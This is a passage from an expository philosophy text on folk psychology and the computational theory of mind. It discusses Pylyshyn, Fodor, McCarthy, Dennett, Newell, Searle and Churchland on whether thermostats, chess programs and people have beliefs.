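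| Level | What the explanation mentions | The bad forecast | The witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | What the system's states are about, and its goals | The economic theory was wrong | He dials 1 because he wants an ambulance |
| Symbolic | The codes and the operations on them | The program had a bug | He dials a wrong digit because he lost his place in the number |
| Physical | Electronics or biology | The power failed | His finger slips because he is trembling |

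A device can require more than one kind of explanation. If a calculator prints faint digits, we look for a mechanical fault. If it takes longer to compute sines than sums, we need to know what method it uses. If it gives the logarithm of 1 unusually fast, the manufacturer may have stored that answer.

In LibreTexts' *Chapter Overview*, Michael Dawson, who took his doctorate under Pylyshyn, calls the 1984 book a manifesto for classical cognitive science. But he is not sure that the semantic level is separate from the symbolic one. Pylyshyn had written, in a passage Dawson quotes in LibreTexts' *The Cognitive Vocabulary*, that only the semantic level captures "the regularities that tie goals, beliefs, and actions together in a rational manner". Dawson replies that, in practice, researchers who build computer models choose formal rules that will make sense under their intended interpretation,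 and then run the rules. If he is right, a description at the semantic level may describe what the programmer intended without adding any laws of its own.

Pylyshyn's appeal to rationality also set him apart from Davidson, who had used rationality to argue against strict psychological laws. Pylyshyn thought that the rational pattern in people's behaviour was one of the main things a science of mind had to explain.

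### Matching the steps as well as the output

Psychologists who accept the symbolic level still have to find out which operations people perform. Two systems can give the same answers by different methods, as Cummins's two multiplying machines do. Pylyshyn called systems weakly equivalent if they give the same answers, and strongly equivalent only if they also go through the same steps. He imagined two theories that predict people's response times equally well. One calculates the times from an equation, while in the other they depend on how many operations the person carries out. He thought any psychologist would prefer the second, and he took this to show that psychologists wanted strong equivalence, whether or not they said so.

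To count steps, we have to know what a single step is. Multiplication takes one step on a computer that has it as a basic operation, and many steps on a computer that can only add. Pylyshyn called the fixed basic operations of a mind or computer its functional architecture. In *Why "Computing" Requires Symbols*, he insisted on distinguishing the machine from the encoded rules and representations it uses.

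A computer's basic operations are listed in its manual, but nobody has a manual for the mind, so in *Computation and cognition* (1980) Pylyshyn proposed a test for deciding what belongs to its architecture. He called a process cognitively penetrable if it changes in a rationally connected way when the person's beliefs or goals change. The witness's choice of number is penetrable, because he will hang up and dial 999 if a shopkeeper tells him that this is the emergency number here. His pupils shrink in bright light whatever he believes, so this response is impenetrable and needs no explanation in terms of what he represents. Fright at seeing the crash may also quicken his pulse, but this change does not make his pulse penetrable, because a faster pulse is not a conclusion that he draws from what he saw.

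The test had consequences for experiments on mental images. In the 1970s, Stephen Kosslyn and his colleagues asked people to memorise a map of an island and then imagine a speck moving from one landmark to another. People took longer when the landmarks were further apart. Kosslyn took this as evidence that mental images occupy an inner medium that works somewhat like a surface, with parts that are nearer to or further from each other. Pylyshyn thought that people knew longer journeys take longer and had acted out the journey as they understood the task. When he asked people for the compass direction from one landmark to another instead, their response times did not rise with distance. If the delay depends on what people think they are supposed to do, it is not evidence of a fixed medium. But the compass result is not decisive, since people may be able to work out a direction without scanning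 an image.

Pylyshyn also wanted such a test because a programmer who can adjust both the basic operations and the program can fit almost any set of results after the fact. He called this the degrees-of-freedom problem. It is much the same problem as the endless excuses in the umbrella case, and the remedy is similar. He wanted psychologists to establish the architecture and the program by separate evidence.

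He also used the test to limit what we should count as belief. In *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, Pylyshyn (1999) argued that an important part of vision is impenetrable. For example, two lines of equal length can still look unequal after we have measured them. The visual system works as though it assumed that light usually comes from above and that most surfaces are smooth. It does so without consulting a statement of these assumptions, because its structure rules out interpretations that do not fit them. We do not call them beliefs, for the same reason that we do not say planets believe the laws of motion, though their orbits conform to them. A detective weighing clues, by contrast, does draw on what he believes about the crime.

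### Fodor's inner sentences

Fodor gave the most detailed account of how the codes might work. In 1968 he argued that someone who ties his shoelaces relies on stored instructions that he may be unable to recite. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he discussed the system of symbols in which a mind could store such instructions.

Fodor first argued that to choose between actions, a creature has to represent the actions open to it, their likely results, and how much it would like each result. Babies and many animals seem to do this in simple cases without speaking a language, so the symbols they use cannot be those of any spoken language. He then argued that children need these symbols to learn English. On his account, a child learns a word by guessing what it applies to and testing the guess, and she can do this only if she can already represent the guess. If she had learned her inner language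 in the same way, she would have needed another language before that, and so on without end. He concluded that the inner language is innate.

The conclusion seems to commit Fodor to saying that a child is born with the materials for nearly every idea she will ever have, including the idea of a carburettor. Many philosophers took this as a reason to reject one of the premises. In *Issues in the Foundations of Cognitive Psychology*, a thesis that Fodor supervised, Stabler (1981) argued that some plausible theories of language learning do not require virtually all concepts to be innate.

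Fodor explained propositional attitudes in terms of the inner language. To believe that it is raining is to stand in a certain computational relation to an inner sentence that means that it is raining, and to hope that it is raining is to stand in a different relation to a sentence with the same meaning. Philosophers often picture these relations as boxes. A sentence in the belief box guides a person's inferences and plans, and a sentence in the desire box sets goals. The boxes need not be places in the brain, because they stand for different ways the system uses sentences.

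A toy program shows how this could work in the case of the witness. Its belief box contains the string "IF I DIAL 911 THEN HELP COMES", and its desire box contains "HELP COMES". The program follows these steps:

1. Take a string from the desire box.
2. Search the belief box for a string that begins with "IF" and has the desired string after "THEN".
3. Copy whatever stands between "IF" and "THEN" into an intention box.
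4. Carry out the instruction in the intention box, keeping track of how much of it remains.

At the third step, the program copies "I DIAL 911", which leaves one digit to dial after 9 and 1. It only compares the shapes of strings, so it would run the same way if a programmer replaced "HELP COMES" everywhere with "XQ7". But if the strings mean what they seem to mean, the program does what it believes will get it what it wants. It conforms to the belief-desire generalisation without containing a statement of it, and we can see why. Kinetic theory explains the behaviour of gases in the same way.

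The toy program leaves out nearly everything that makes choosing difficult, such as conflicting desires and actions that the agent cannot perform. But there is a reason its rules fit what its symbols mean, which Pylyshyn showed with a simpler example. If you know that John is married to Mary or to Susan, and you find out that he is not married to Susan, you conclude that he is married to Mary. The inference has the form "P or Q; not Q; therefore P". If the first two statements are true, so is the conclusion, whatever P and Q stand for. A machine can therefore apply the rule by checking the shapes of the symbols, with no information about John, and it will never go from true statements to a false one. In the 1930s, logicians showed how to mechanise much reasoning in this way.

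This partly answers Honderich's objection to Davidson, that an event's being a desire makes no difference to what it causes. On Fodor's account, the physical form of the inner sentence moves the witness's finger. A desire with a different content would usually have a different form, and so different effects.

Fodor claimed in 1980 that there was no remotely plausible alternative to treating attitudes as relations to representations. There are now several rivals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* lists computational accounts of the mind that do without a language of thought, and some of their supporters think that a system can compute without representing anything. Fodor's account also works best for deduction, and by 1983 he doubted that it could be extended to general reasoning.

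### Thoughts in a world that is not there

If mental processes depend only on the form of inner sentences, it makes no difference to them whether the sentences are true or what they refer to. Fodor called this the formality condition. He explored it in "Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology", a 1980 essay that Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*. Fodor recommended that psychologists explain thinking as though it made no difference what was outside the mind, though he did not share the solipsist's belief that nothing exists outside his own mind.

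Fodor illustrated this with a computer program by Terry Winograd that could arrange simulated toy blocks on request, make simple plans and discuss what it had done. Winograd had set up the computer's memory as it would have been if the blocks were real, so any beliefs the program had about them were false. Fodor observed that this made no difference to how the program ran. He gave a similar account of a machine that answers questions about baseball. When it prints "Robin Roberts won 28", the programmer takes this to be about a pitcher, but that interpretation has no effect on the machine's computations.

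Fodor thought this was the right approach to people too, because what people do depends on how they represent things to themselves. Suppose John wants to meet a woman who lives next door to him, but he thinks she lives in Latvia. It is true of his neighbour that he wants to meet her, but he will not ring her doorbell, and we could not predict this unless we knew how he thought of her. Similarly, Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but would have been horrified at the idea of marrying his mother, though they were the same woman. We can explain the difference by supposing that he had two inner sentences with different forms. The approach also fits the witness, who will dial the same three digits even if, unknown to him, the crash is a film stunt and the telephone is a prop.

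But the formality condition rules out parts of what we ordinarily call psychology. There could be a formal psychology of belief but not of knowledge, because a person can know only what is true, and so knowing depends on the world as well as on what is in the head. Seeing is ruled out for the same reason, since a person can see only what is there.

The condition also does not always fit our ordinary way of saying who believes what. Suppose Misha and Sam each think "I'm ill". Their inner sentences may have the same form, and we need to class the two thoughts together to explain why both men go to bed. But Misha's thought is about Misha and Sam's is about Sam, so one may be true and the other false. Fodor recommended classifying thoughts in both ways, by form and partly by what they are about. This is sensible, but it leaves a psychologist with two sets of categories that do not always match.

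Fodor accepted that somebody ought to explain how symbols connect with the world, but he doubted that a science of this connection would ever be practical. To explain how thoughts about salt relate to salt, psychologists would need the right scientific description of salt, and the same goes for everything else people can think about, so they would have to wait until the other sciences were complete.

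### What each man thought science must keep

By the time of *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor was more willing to take on the question of reference. The book sets out his three conditions for vindicating commonsense psychology. Inner sentences could plainly have causal powers, and the toy program suggests how belief-desire generalisations could be largely true of them, which would meet two of the conditions. The third is that the states can be true or false. But the shape of an inner sentence does not make it true or false, because the sentence first has to be about something.

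Fodor tried to explain what an inner symbol means by what causes it. Dogs cause people to think "dog", but so do foxes on dark nights, and we do not want to say that the symbol means "dog or fox in the dark". He suggested that the link between foxes and the symbol depends on the link between dogs and the symbol. Foxes would not set off the symbol if dogs did not, whereas dogs would still set it off if foxes never did. So the symbol means "dog", and a person who applies it to a fox has made a mistake. Critics have offered many counterexamples, and it is not obvious that we can tell which link depends on which without already knowing what the symbol means.

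Stabler's easier answer was that theorists interpret the symbols. We say that a tape carries a speech or that a calculator's states stand for numbers because this helps us describe what the device does, although the device does not take its states to stand for anything. Stabler thought psychologists could treat unconscious representations the same way. This is enough for many scientific purposes, but it would not have satisfied Fodor. If the witness's thought is about the driver only because a psychologist finds it useful to say so, then his belief that the driver is hurt is not the kind of fact about him that Fodor's realism requires.

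For Fodor, therefore, the science had to recognise beliefs and desires, and most of what folk psychology implies about them had to turn out true, though he expected researchers to test and elaborate folk psychology. Pylyshyn required less. He thought that psychologists could not do without the term "believes", some way of saying what people believe, and some process of inference that leads from old beliefs to new ones. Beyond that, he was willing to let the categories change. He assigned some of the mind's abilities to the functional architecture, whose workings are not explained by beliefs and goals. But he also wanted to explain much of perception and memory, which folk psychology barely covers, in terms of what people represent.

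So Pylyshyn could accept more damage to folk psychology than Fodor could. Suppose we discovered that people often fail to act on their strongest desire, even when nothing prevents them. That would threaten Fodor's condition that the generalisations be largely true, but Pylyshyn could still say that we need to know what people believe and want in order to describe the failures.

### Can laws about content have formal mechanisms?

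Stephen Stich, who by 1983 favoured a psychology of inner syntax without content, thought Fodor was trying to have it both ways. Fodor's laws apply to mental states because of what they are about, but the mechanisms he proposes work entirely by form. It seems, then, that psychologists could state the laws in terms of form and leave out content. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, calls this Stich's puzzle.

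Fodor replied that scientists usually state a law in one vocabulary and describe its mechanism in another. For example, tall parents tend to have tall children, and geneticists explain this by describing genes, which are not themselves tall. Similarly, he said, the laws of psychology are intentional and their mechanisms are computational. He also suggested that different people might obey the same psychological law through different computations, in which case we could not restate it as a law about form.

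This is a good answer to the charge that a formal mechanism automatically makes content redundant. Devitt accepts something like it for the step from one thought to another, where the form of the thoughts does seem to be enough. But other laws describe how perception leads to thought and thought leads to action. For example, seeing a woman called Maggie tends to cause thoughts about Maggie. An inner symbol is about her partly because of its connection with her, which its relations to other symbols could never supply. So, in Devitt's view, form does not implement content in the way Fodor needs.

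Fodor's comparison with height is weakest at the same point. A person's genes, diet and health largely determine how tall she will be. But everything in Misha's head could be just as it is in Sam's, and their thoughts would still be about different people. In 1987 Fodor answered by giving psychology a thinner sort of content, which Misha and Sam share. This content is a rule that maps a thinker's situation to what he is thinking about, so "I'm ill" is about Misha when Misha thinks it and about Sam when Sam does. Devitt objects that it is unclear how such a rule could affect what people do.

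Devitt also cites evidence that people are bad at some simple inferences. Many people who are told that if it is raining the match is off, and that the match is on, do not conclude that it is not raining. A formal mechanism can explain such mistakes as easily as it explains correct reasoning. This favours Fodor's mechanism but is awkward for Pylyshyn, who thought rational connections belonged to the semantic level.

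### Reference without meanings

Fodor gave up the thinner sort of content in the 1990s. In *Minds without Meanings* (2015), he and Pylyshyn argued that psychologists do not need meanings over and above reference. Philosophers since Gottlob Frege had introduced such meanings largely to deal with cases like that of Jocasta, where a person has two different thoughts about one thing. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that the difference in form between the two inner symbols was enough to deal with these cases, and that the content of each symbol is just what it refers to.

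Fodor and Pylyshyn then needed an account of reference, and Pylyshyn had spent years on experiments that seemed to provide the simplest case. In a typical experiment, people look at eight identical dots on a screen. Four flash, and then all eight move at random. Most people can keep track of the four. They cannot do it by remembering a description, because the dots look the same and keep changing places. Pylyshyn inferred that the visual system attaches a small number of pointers to objects without describing them. With such a pointer, the witness could refer to the car in front of him before having any opinion about it. But he also thinks about an ambulance out of sight at a depot, and their account of reference to things that nobody present can perceive was much less detailed.

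Doing without meanings also leads to some false predictions. If content is only reference, Oedipus's desire to marry Jocasta has the same content as a desire to marry his mother. A law that mentions only content will therefore predict that he avoids the wedding if he wants not to marry his mother. Fodor had already said in the 1990s that such cases are exceptions of the kind that the clause "other things being equal" covers. He thought they had to be rare, because people who often failed to recognise the things they cared about would seldom get what they wanted.

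## The first rules for saying that a machine believes, 1976 to 1986

The toy program that dials 911 has a belief box and a desire box only because a programmer chose those names. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned AI researchers against taking such names seriously. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he set out to show. McDermott called these labels "wishful mnemonics", according to a blog post by Ireson-Paine. He suggested renaming the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it did part of what understanding involves. He thought the name of the General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program from the 1950s, had caused needless excitement.

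But renaming the belief box doesn't show that the program has no beliefs, since the cells in a human brain have no labels either. McDermott's warning means we need a rule that doesn't depend on labels, and philosophers and computer scientists proposed several around this time.

Suppose a woman is playing chess against a computer. She feels cold and turns up the thermostat, and the heating comes on. Then she attacks the computer's queen, and the program moves it to safety. It is natural to say that the thermostat thinks the room is too cold and that the program wants to save its queen. The rules differ on whether either statement is true.

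### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, had the most permissive rule. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that it is legitimate to say a machine believes something when the statement expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair it. He thought that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but not very useful.

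McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting and on when it is a degree below. In between, it leaves the heat as it is. He gave it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about the weather, its own beliefs, or even whether the heat is on. In his account, it doesn't need to understand the concept of cold, because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat. He admitted that he partly meant to provoke people who thought this way of talking was sloppy.

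He did find the description useful at home. When his upstairs rooms became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed they were too cold, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither thermostat was wrong, because the cause was a stuck valve, but each guess helped him decide where to look. The description also applies to thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways, much as "He believes a driver is hurt" applies to witnesses who have little in common physically.

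Ascribing beliefs is more useful with complicated programs. McCarthy's example was a time-sharing system, which divides one computer's time among many users. If it refuses to run a user's program, an engineer might guess that it believes he has used up his quota or has just had a turn. She can often test these guesses while knowing little about the system's inner workings. With a complete listing of the program, she could in principle work out its behaviour without mentioning beliefs. But she usually can't observe its current state, and a simulation might be a billion times too slow.

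If any machine can have beliefs, we need some way to tell good ascriptions from silly ones. McCarthy doubted that anyone could write a formula that picks out the beliefs of every possible machine. He proposed criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs at once:

- The set should include the obvious consequences of what is in it, and be as consistent as possible.
- It should change sensibly as the machine receives new information.
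- The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals.
- If the machine makes statements, they should be among its beliefs, unless we think it has a reason to lie.
- We should ascribe as few beliefs as will account for the behaviour.

Under the last criterion, the best set of beliefs to ascribe to a stone is the empty set, because a stone does nothing that needs explaining.

McCarthy compared this with breaking a cipher. A codebreaker never proves that her solution is the only one, but two different solutions almost never make sense of the same message, unless it is very short. The thermostat, the example that made his rule famous, is like a very short message because it does so little that more than one reading fits. The rule therefore does little to settle what it believes. McCarthy offered a second reading, on which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature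 is and another about what it should be, and he said it was not clear which reading was better.

McCarthy (1983) also preferred to ask about each human quality separately, and advised against asking whether machines have minds. If we define a mind as having most human qualities, the answer for existing machines is no, and we lose the help that everyday psychology could give us.

### Predicting a system by treating it as rational

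McCarthy thought that a Martian would need much the same intellectual structure as ours to solve the same problems, and he noted that Daniel Dennett had expressed similar views in 1971. Dennett's main example was a chess computer. We can try to predict its next move from its circuits, which he called the physical stance, or from its program, which he called the design stance. We can also take the intentional stance and assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will choose a sensible move. The woman does this when she expects the program to rescue its queen, and she doesn't need to know how it works.

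Dennett held that something is a believer if the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide range of what it does. This test excludes a lectern. Saying that it stays where it is because it wants to be at the centre of the world and believes it is already there gives us no new predictions. A thermostat does a little better, and Dennett was willing to put it at the very bottom of the scale of believers, though anyone who knows how thermostats work can predict its behaviour just as well from its design.

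His critics complained that this makes belief depend on who is looking. Dennett answered in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item, whether or not anyone has found that description. A picture might consist of 900 dots in alternating blocks of black and white, with nine dots reversed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 binary digits. Describing the blocks and then giving the positions of the nine exceptions, at about ten digits each, takes about 90 digits plus the brief description of the blocks. The blocks are therefore a real pattern, even though the picture does not fit it exactly. If every dot's colour were random, there would almost certainly be no such saving.

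McCarthy and Dennett both illustrated their views with the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off according to a simple rule. People have shown how to build computers out of these cells. McCarthy imagined robots built this way that know all the physics of their world. They could simulate it only more slowly than it runs, so he claimed they would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to each other in order to compete. Dennett imagined a chess computer in the same world. An observer could predict its moves by calculating the future of every cell. She could also ask which move would be best and get nearly the same result with a tiny fraction of the work, though she would sometimes be wrong.

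This is also a good answer to the worry that belief-desire generalisations have too many exceptions to be about anything. But Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no further fact about which was right. Fodor could not accept this, because for him there is a fact about which sentences are in the belief box. In 1981 Ned Block raised a different problem by describing a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. A chess machine could use a similar table that lists a good move for every position. The woman could predict its moves by treating it as rational, though nothing in the machine would be working out a move.

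Allen Newell, who had helped write the General Problem Solver, made a similar proposal in "The Knowledge Level", a 1980 lecture published in 1982. He thought computer systems have a level of description above that of symbols. At this level, we list an agent's goals, the actions open to it and what it knows. We then apply the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. This is the belief-desire generalisation with "knows" in place of "believes". Newell defined knowledge as whatever we can ascribe to an agent so that the principle yields its behaviour. Smedslund would have recognised the principle, used this way, as a truism. It tells us something only if we keep the ascribed knowledge fixed and check whether it also predicts what the agent does next.

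Chess exposes a weakness in the idea. The rules of the game settle which moves are best in every position, so an agent that knew the rules and everything that follows from them would play perfectly, but neither the woman nor the program does. Newell accepted that predictions at this level are only approximate, and that we often have to look at how the system stores and uses its symbols. McCarthy had been more cautious, requiring only that a machine believe the obvious consequences of its beliefs.

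Kirsh (1983), in *Representation and Rationality*, an Oxford thesis on this approach, argued that states of knowledge could be as real as any states in science. He denied that this commits anyone to a language of thought, which is only one of many ways for a system to use what it knows. But he doubted that the approach would work for open-ended deliberation. In a game with fixed rules, we can say what a good player must know. When a player is deciding whether to finish the game or go home, almost anything could matter.

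### The Chinese room

John Searle thought that successful prediction was irrelevant. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) accepted the use of computers as tools for studying the mind, which he called weak AI. He argued against strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. Harnad recalls in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* that Pylyshyn secured the paper for the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1979.

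Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a supply of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions, all in Chinese. He compares the shapes with those in the book and passes out whatever characters the rules require. Chinese readers find the answers sensible, but he has no idea what the story is about. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

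Searle claimed that his argument covers any computer simulation of mental phenomena, so it should cover our chess program. A clerk could carry out the program's instructions as operations on numbers and beat the woman without knowing he was playing a game. Searle also criticized McCarthy's thermostat example. He said a theory of mind should explain what separates minds from thermostats, and one that attributes beliefs to both fails to do so. He thought brains produce understanding through their causal powers, as stomachs produce digestion. He allowed that a machine made of other materials might have the same powers, but not just because it ran a certain program.

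One popular reply was that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, and he would still understand nothing. McCarthy (1990), in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, objected that the man would then be running one program by means of another, as computers do all the time, and that what is true of one program need not be true of the other. This seems a fair answer to the claim that the system can't understand Chinese because the man doesn't, but it gives us no reason to think that the system does.

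In a short commentary on the paper, Fodor conceded more than most. He agreed that running the same program as a brain does not, by itself, give a machine the beliefs and desires of the creature that has the brain. He had argued in the same year that mental processes are insensitive to what symbols refer to, so he could hardly have disagreed. But he thought that a machine might have beliefs if its symbols had the right causal connections with things in the world. Searle had imagined himself shuffling symbols inside a robot with a camera and moving arms, and argued that he would still understand nothing. Fodor replied that this shows only that a causal connection running through a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind. He admitted that nobody could yet say what the right kind was.

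Searle answered that the man in the room will not learn what the symbols mean, no matter what causes them to arrive. He and Fodor agreed that a program is not enough, but disagreed about what else is needed. Searle did not say which powers of the brain matter. Fodor later tried to specify which causal connections give symbols their meaning, using examples about dogs and foxes, but his account attracted many counterexamples.

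In *The 'causal power' of machines*, Pylyshyn (1980) challenged Searle with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace your brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to inputs exactly as the old cells did. You would go on talking just as before. If Searle is right that matching what the cells do is not enough, at some point you might stop meaning anything by your words, although nobody else could tell. Pylyshyn thought this was absurd. Searle can reply that the chips might have the right powers, but then he needs a way to find out whether they do. However, the example does not explain what makes a symbol refer to anything, and Pylyshyn had no worked-out theory of that.

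The argument over Searle's Chinese room tends to treat as one question whether a program's symbols represent anything and whether the program believes anything. *Representation in classical computational theories* argues that a computer's symbols need not be like ordinary beliefs to count as representations. If so, the codes in a chess program might represent the positions of the pieces even if Searle is right that the program believes nothing.

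### Crumpled shirts and paramecia

Fodor had to explain why, if people act on inner representations, we shouldn't say the same about a paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims away from bright light. In "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986), he tried to distinguish the two by proposing that people, unlike paramecia, respond to properties that appear in no scientific law.

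Laws of nature do mention the brightness of light. They do not mention crumpled shirts, which have no physical property in common that other things lack. Of course, laws apply to every crumpled shirt, but they apply because of its mass or its chemistry. Yet a man may iron a shirt because it is crumpled. Fodor called properties like this "nonnomic", from the Greek word for law, and explained how we manage to respond to them:

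1. The shirt reflects light, which affects the man's eyes according to physical laws.
2. His senses register properties such as brightness, edges and colour.
3. From these he infers that he is looking at a crumpled shirt.
4. He now represents the thing as a crumpled shirt, and this leads him to iron it.

There is no law about crumpled shirts, but there may be a psychological law about what people do when they think they see one. Pylyshyn argued similarly that no physical law mentions road accidents, yet people respond to them. Fodor thought that a paramecium never gets beyond something like the second step, and neither does a thermostat.

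In *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind*, a University of Massachusetts dissertation, Campbell (1990) turned this into an explicit test, by which a creature has mental representations if and only if it can respond selectively to nonnomic properties. Campbell then argued that the test is of no use, because on Fodor's own account the light from the shirt is enough to produce the man's sensory states, which together with his other inner states produce the ironing. We can therefore explain what he does on each occasion without mentioning that the thing was a crumpled shirt.

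Campbell also charged Fodor with arguing in a circle. Being the sun is a nonnomic property too, since another star with the same mass and radiation would have the same effects. Paramecia usually swim away from the sun, so one could say that they recognise it and sometimes mistake a lamp for it. We want to answer that they respond only to brightness. But Campbell says our only solid evidence for this would be that they do not represent the sun, which is what the test was supposed to tell us.

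Fodor had anticipated some of this and offered three signs that a creature is responding to the shirt and not just to the light. The creature may say that it sees a shirt. Its behaviour may match the presence of shirts better than the presence of any particular pattern of light. And other creatures may not behave that way in the same light. Campbell replied that we rely on the first sign only because we already take speech to express what someone represents. As for the second, suppose Fred calls for help whenever he sees a car accident, and film stunts always fool him. His calls then match "accidents or stunts" even better than they match accidents, and we could invent endless other properties in this way.

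The charge of circularity seems too strong, because we can do experiments without first deciding what the paramecium or the man represents. If we replace the sun with a lamp of the same brightness, the paramecium still swims away. If we show the man a different shirt, folded differently and in dimmer light, he still reaches for the iron, but if we tell him it is a wax model, he does not. Fodor's test does not settle Campbell's better question, which is why we must call the state these cases have in common a representation when we could describe it simply by its causes and effects.

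### The same three cases under each rule

Unlike the other rules, Pylyshyn's penetrability test sorts the processes within a system. A process passes if it changes in a rationally connected way when beliefs or goals change, so we can use the test to check whether anything in the system depends on beliefs at all. The thermostat responds sensibly when the woman turns up the dial. But if she learns that somebody has left a lamp next to the sensor, she will discount the reading, and nothing we tell the thermostat would make it do the same. The chess program's choice of move depends on its information about the whole position, and in some programs also on whether a draw would be good enough.

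A change in behaviour is not enough to justify saying that a machine believes something. Campbell mentions a cheap chess computer that replies differently to the same move depending on whether its owner has set it to level 1 or level 2. Nobody would explain this by saying that the computer believes it ought to play worse on level 1.

The table marks a verdict as "given" if the rule's author stated it and "inferred" if it only seems to follow from the rule. Newell stated his rule in general terms, so all the verdicts under it are inferred.

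| Rule | Thermostat | Chess program | Woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy's legitimate and useful ascription | Yes, though it is of little use (given) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (given) |
| Dennett's intentional stance | Yes, but only just (given) | Yes (given) | Yes (given) |
| Newell's knowledge level | Probably not, since it has no symbols (inferred) | Yes, approximately (inferred) | Yes, approximately (inferred) |
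| Searle's causal powers | No (given) | Not because of its program (inferred) | Yes (given) |
| Fodor's response to nonnomic properties | No (given) | Probably (inferred) | Yes (given) |
| Pylyshyn's cognitive penetrability | No process passes (inferred) | Choice of move passes, if its codes count as beliefs and goals (inferred) | Choice of move passes, but the response of her pupils to light does not (given) |

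McCarthy would probably have said that chess programs have beliefs, because he wrote that most machines able to solve problems seem to have them. It is harder to guess what Fodor would have said. No physical law mentions being in check, and the positions in which a king is in check have no simple physical feature in common, so a chess program seems to respond to a nonnomic property. But someone could object, as Campbell did about the shirt, that the program responds only to the electrical codes it receives. Even if it does respond to a nonnomic property, Fodor's commentary on Searle implies that its symbols would also need the right connections with the world, and a program whose only contact with the game is through a keyboard may not have them.

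The rules differ most over the chess program when its opponent can predict it well. When Campbell played against a computer, he would think "It thought that I would try to double my rooks", and he found this a good way to explain its moves, though he did not believe that the computer was thinking. For Dennett, the program is a believer if such explanations keep working across a wide range of positions, and no further evidence is needed. Searle would want to know what the machine's physical parts can do, and Fodor would want to know what its symbols are connected to.

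## The case that folk psychology is false, from 1978

McCarthy, Dennett, Searle and Fodor disagreed about whether a chess program has beliefs, but they all accepted that its human opponent does. Stephen Stich and Paul Churchland questioned even that. In 1978 Stich argued that a science of the mind would have little use for beliefs as we ordinarily conceive of them. Three years later Churchland argued that such beliefs probably don't exist.

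### Churchland's argument

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, began by arguing that folk psychology is a theory, like those in physics. Physicists use phrases like "has a mass of *n* kilograms", where any number can replace *n*, and their laws rely on arithmetic. A body of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f* divided by *m*. Everyday psychology has phrases like "believes that *p*", where any proposition can replace *p*, and its laws rely on logic. Someone who believes that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, will believe that *q*, barring confusion or distraction. Someone who hopes that *p* and discovers that *p* is pleased that *p*. A theory can be wrong, so people may be wrong to feel certain that they have beliefs, just as they were once wrong to feel certain that they could see the heavens turning.

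Some philosophers deny that folk psychology is a theory. Gall argues that the way people use words like "believe" in daily life does not fit the description of a theory. Bogdan, in *Mental Attitudes and Common Sense Psychology*, also calls folk psychology a practice, but he adds that a practice succeeds systematically only if the notions that guide it capture real properties of the things it deals with. If he is right, Churchland can still ask whether people have the properties those notions are meant to capture, even if folk psychology is a practice.

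Churchland then listed things that folk psychology leaves largely unexplained, including sleep, mental illness, memory, creative imagination and the ability to catch a ball on the run. He thought learning was especially difficult for folk psychology to explain. If learning consists of storing and manipulating beliefs, that account can't explain how an infant first learns to store and manipulate them.

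In *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, Horgan and Woodward (1985) replied that nobody should decide in advance what a theory has to cover. Eighteenth-century chemists used the same factors to explain why metals are shiny and what compounds they form. Critics then faulted Lavoisier's chemistry because it explained only the compounds. They were wrong to expect one theory to explain both, and it may be equally wrong to expect an account of why people take umbrellas to explain sleep. Horgan and Woodward also pointed out that psychologists had developed detailed theories of memory and vision using concepts much like belief. Their reply is good for most of the list but less convincing about learning, since folk psychology is supposed to cover how people come to believe things. Fodor answered that infants are born with an inner language, which many philosophers found hard to accept.

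Churchland's next charge was that folk psychology had stagnated. People once thought that the wind could be angry and the moon jealous, but over the last two or three thousand years they have come to apply such explanations literally only to humans and other higher animals. Churchland thought we are hardly better at explaining even human behaviour than Sophocles was. Horgan and Woodward answered that people today are more willing to appeal to unconscious motives, and probably more willing to explain an action by the situation than by fixed character. They also compared the ordinary user of folk psychology to a detective, who wants to know what caused a particular event rather than to find new laws. People have judged for thousands of years that a rock broke a pot, and the age of such judgements doesn't make them false. But Churchland's complaint was that folk psychology had stood still despite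 a large backlog of unsolved problems, so this reply depends on showing that those problems are for other theories to solve.

Churchland thought folk psychology did worst when compared with the other sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience support one another, and he saw no sign that anyone would derive the categories of folk psychology from them. Horgan and Woodward agreed that such a derivation was unlikely but denied that beliefs need one. On Davidson's view, every particular belief is some event in the brain, although no strict law connects kinds of belief with kinds of brain event. If Davidson is right, beliefs can exist and cause actions even though neuroscientists never find a category that matches "believes that it is raining". This shows a gap in Churchland's argument, but it also brings back Honderich's objection that, on Davidson's view, an event's being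 a belief seems to make no difference to what it causes.

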